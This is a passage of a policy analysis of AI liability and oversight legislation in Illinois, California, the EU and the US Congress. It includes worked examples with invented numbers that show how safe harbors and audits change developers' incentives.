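### The waiver that Amodei requested

Bessent accused the companies of offering to slow down only if the government gave them a waiver on liability. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. His plan did include a waiver, but according to FedScoop it was only "for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked towards voluntary standards.

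Amodei was asking for relief from antitrust law. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if they want the time for safety tests. His waiver would let them discuss such a delay with less fear of prosecution. If a criminal later used one of their models to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer just as it could without the waiver.

Bessent had a better case against OpenAI, which had supported an actual limit on liability in Illinois. A legislator who treated the two requests as the same might reject the antitrust waiver to protect victims' right to sue, which would block a safety measure without giving victims anything.

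### Protection in return for a published report

Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected developers from claims over critical harms if they published safety reports. Victims would have had to prove more than carelessness to win.

An invented example shows how one-sided this exchange could be. A developer with $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing a critical harm, and without the bill victims would have a 40% chance of proving negligence. The protection is worth

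1% × 40% × $5 billion = $20 million

to the developer. If the report costs $1 million to write, the developer gains $19 million. The public loses a $20 million incentive for care and receives a document that no outsider has to check.

For the very worst accidents, shielding developers from liability weakens deterrence less than it seems to, because a developer that would go bankrupt anyway has little to fear from a larger judgment. Liability's weakness in these cases is a reason to add inspections, but SB 3444 provided only for disclosure. Disclosure might still have helped if it had alerted customers or officials to a danger in time.

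Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires major frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) quotes Pritzker's explanation that states had to protect people because the federal government was unwilling to step in. By his account, the lack of federal oversight encouraged state oversight, and the availability of lawsuits did not discourage it.

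### What an audit is worth under SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney's first version of California's SB 813 was much more generous to developers than the later bill. It would have let the attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

Legislative staff warned in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), that immunity from lawsuits "disincentivizes careful planning". They also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, and that these bodies would audit their own independence. Consumer lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill.

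The Judiciary Committee passed California's SB 813 by 10 votes to 0, but the version of 1 May 2025 replaced the defence with a weaker protection for developers. Certification would create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). BillTrack50 records that the Appropriations Committee held that version back later in May. The presumption was gone when the bill moved again, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

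Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a developer no immunity, no defence, no presumption and no limit on damages. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer can tell the court that an audit met a standard identified under the law. This is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court decides how much it matters.

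Lawyers writing on Mondaq call the clause's meaning unclear but suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause does not require courts to count an audit in the developer's favour. Courts in negligence cases already consider evidence about a company's precautions, so the clause probably adds little to what a developer could have argued without it. An audit that found problems could also help the victim, as test results can.

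The table compares the three versions using invented numbers. A developer has a 10% chance of facing a $100 million claim. Without an audit or certificate, the victim would win 60% of the time, so the developer would expect to pay $6 million. The audit or certificate would cost the developer $2 million.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | Victim's chance of winning | Expected payment | Saving before the $2 million cost |
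|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence | 0% | $0 | $6 million |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2026 | Evidence for the court to weigh | 50% | $5 million | $1 million |

On these numbers, the developer would have paid for certification under either of the first two versions but not for an audit under the enacted one. The law states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California, and that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. A company might still want an audit because customers or investors ask for one, or because it fears that a jury will wonder why it didn't get one.

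The benefit will also take time to arrive. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. But an audit counts only if it meets a standard identified under the law, and the responsible agency has until 2028 to publish its requirements. An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September brought the deadline for much of this work forward to 1 May 2027. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state, although California has not yet required any frontier developer to hire them.

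In SB 813, legislators protected victims' right to sue and removed most of the reward for accepting an audit. If they made the change because consumer lawyers objected, then protecting the right to sue made voluntary audits less attractive, which would be a mild form of crowding out. But legislators could have avoided this by making audits compulsory, as Illinois did. In his order, Newsom moved in that direction by asking for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing approved auditors inside frontier companies and having independent bodies verify the companies' safety plans.

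### Adding oversight and leaving liability alone

The year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California enacted SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described the bill as requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with possible fines for violations. The law doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it gives victims no new claim for damages.

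SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for ignoring its own safety plan even if nobody has been hurt. Legislators had restricted such fines in SB 1047 a year earlier but accepted them in SB 53, which imposes lighter duties. This suggests that the dispute was about how much developers would have to do as well as whether the state should wait for harm.

The European Union also relies mainly on advance duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these developers and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove what had caused their harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did not say that the AI Act had made the directive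 unnecessary.

European victims will still gain some new rights under a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective software, including AI systems, causes injury, damages property or destroys personal data. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose network was damaged by a computer worm would have to rely on other laws.

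The revised directive also ties liability to oversight. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Stricter safety rules therefore make it easier for victims to win. Unlike under a safe harbor, a developer that obeys the rules can still be held liable.

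In the US Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could reach a vote in December. The federal law would override state frontier safety laws, so the total amount of oversight would depend on how strictly the federal government enforced it.

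Senators from both parties were meanwhile discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, a phrase from negligence law. According to a report on Ya Libnan, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. An official would therefore judge the developer's care before an accident, not only a court afterwards. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

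### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and accept regular review by outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that its developer could no longer control.

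Published accounts of the draft do not mention any liability terms, but an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented proposals from the company's "Advanced AI Framework" of June 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that following federal rules should not by itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also wanted Congress to leave common-law claims alone. If the draft follows the framework, it adds oversight without strengthening or weakening victims' claims, so it belongs in a different group from both SB 3444 and the company's 2024 letter.

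Anthropic preferred deterrence in 2024 and opposed pre-harm enforcement, but it later proposed a form of such enforcement. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI is advancing so quickly that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

The proposed power is narrow. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents the leading companies had recently disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. A judge would have to consider possible future harm as well as past harm, but the court could not act against a model whose danger was less immediate. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER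 Act.

### Legislators who want both

In March 2026, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of a bill that would let people sue AI developers for negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty (Stone 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). People could not waive these rights by contract. The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme for advanced AI, and a developer that refused to take part could be fined at least $1 million a day.

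That fine would apply before any harm occurred, so the draft combines strong liability with compulsory testing. But its annual audits of high-risk systems cover political and other bias, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

On 7 October two Democrats released proposals that also complement each other. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters for victims of a computer worm, who usually have no contract with the company whose model helped to build it. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework called for federal safety standards, continuous testing, and independent audits before the release of models that could cause catastrophic harm (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

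Cantwell published an outline rather than a bill, and its strength would depend on the details. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the standards, but the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* points out that the agency usually issues voluntary guidance. Congress would have to make the standards binding before an audit could stop a release.

Trahan is the more informative case because she sponsored both the FRONTIER Act and the CLAIM Act. If better remedies made legislators less interested in advance oversight, it would be surprising for one legislator to work on both within a few months. Other Democrats have also combined the two. Semafor describes a plan from Representative Ro Khanna that includes certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency.

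### How much a stated reason can prove

People choose public reasons partly because they expect them to persuade, so Bessent's praise of liability shows that a senior official thought Congress would find the argument acceptable. It does not show that anyone dropped a testing requirement because of it. To show that, we would need a legislator who supported a particular oversight power until someone pointed out that victims could sue, and none of these episodes includes one.

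We can still check whether someone's other positions fit the argument that liability can replace inspections. Anyone who honestly believes it should oppose exemptions from liability and want developers to have enough money or insurance to pay. Bessent clearly opposes exemptions, but in his reported remarks he does not explain what would happen if the damage bankrupted the developer. Ball's draft would leave common-law claims in place for the next few years, but he added that a healthy AI industry might eventually need profound changes to them. If Congress later limited those claims, the main reason he gave for not regulating development would weaken.

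Newsom and Pritzker did not mention lawsuits as a substitute for regulation. But a legislator who thought the courts were enough might never write a bill, and legislative records would not show that decision. A survey of legislators, like the poll suggested earlier for voters, could reveal such decisions.

The next Congress may provide a better test. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and plan bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His administration has resisted new AI rules, but his treasury secretary has told Congress that developers should be liable, so negotiators may agree more easily on liability than on testing. If they drop a testing requirement and defend the compromise by saying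 that victims can now sue, the successive drafts will show that liability displaced oversight.
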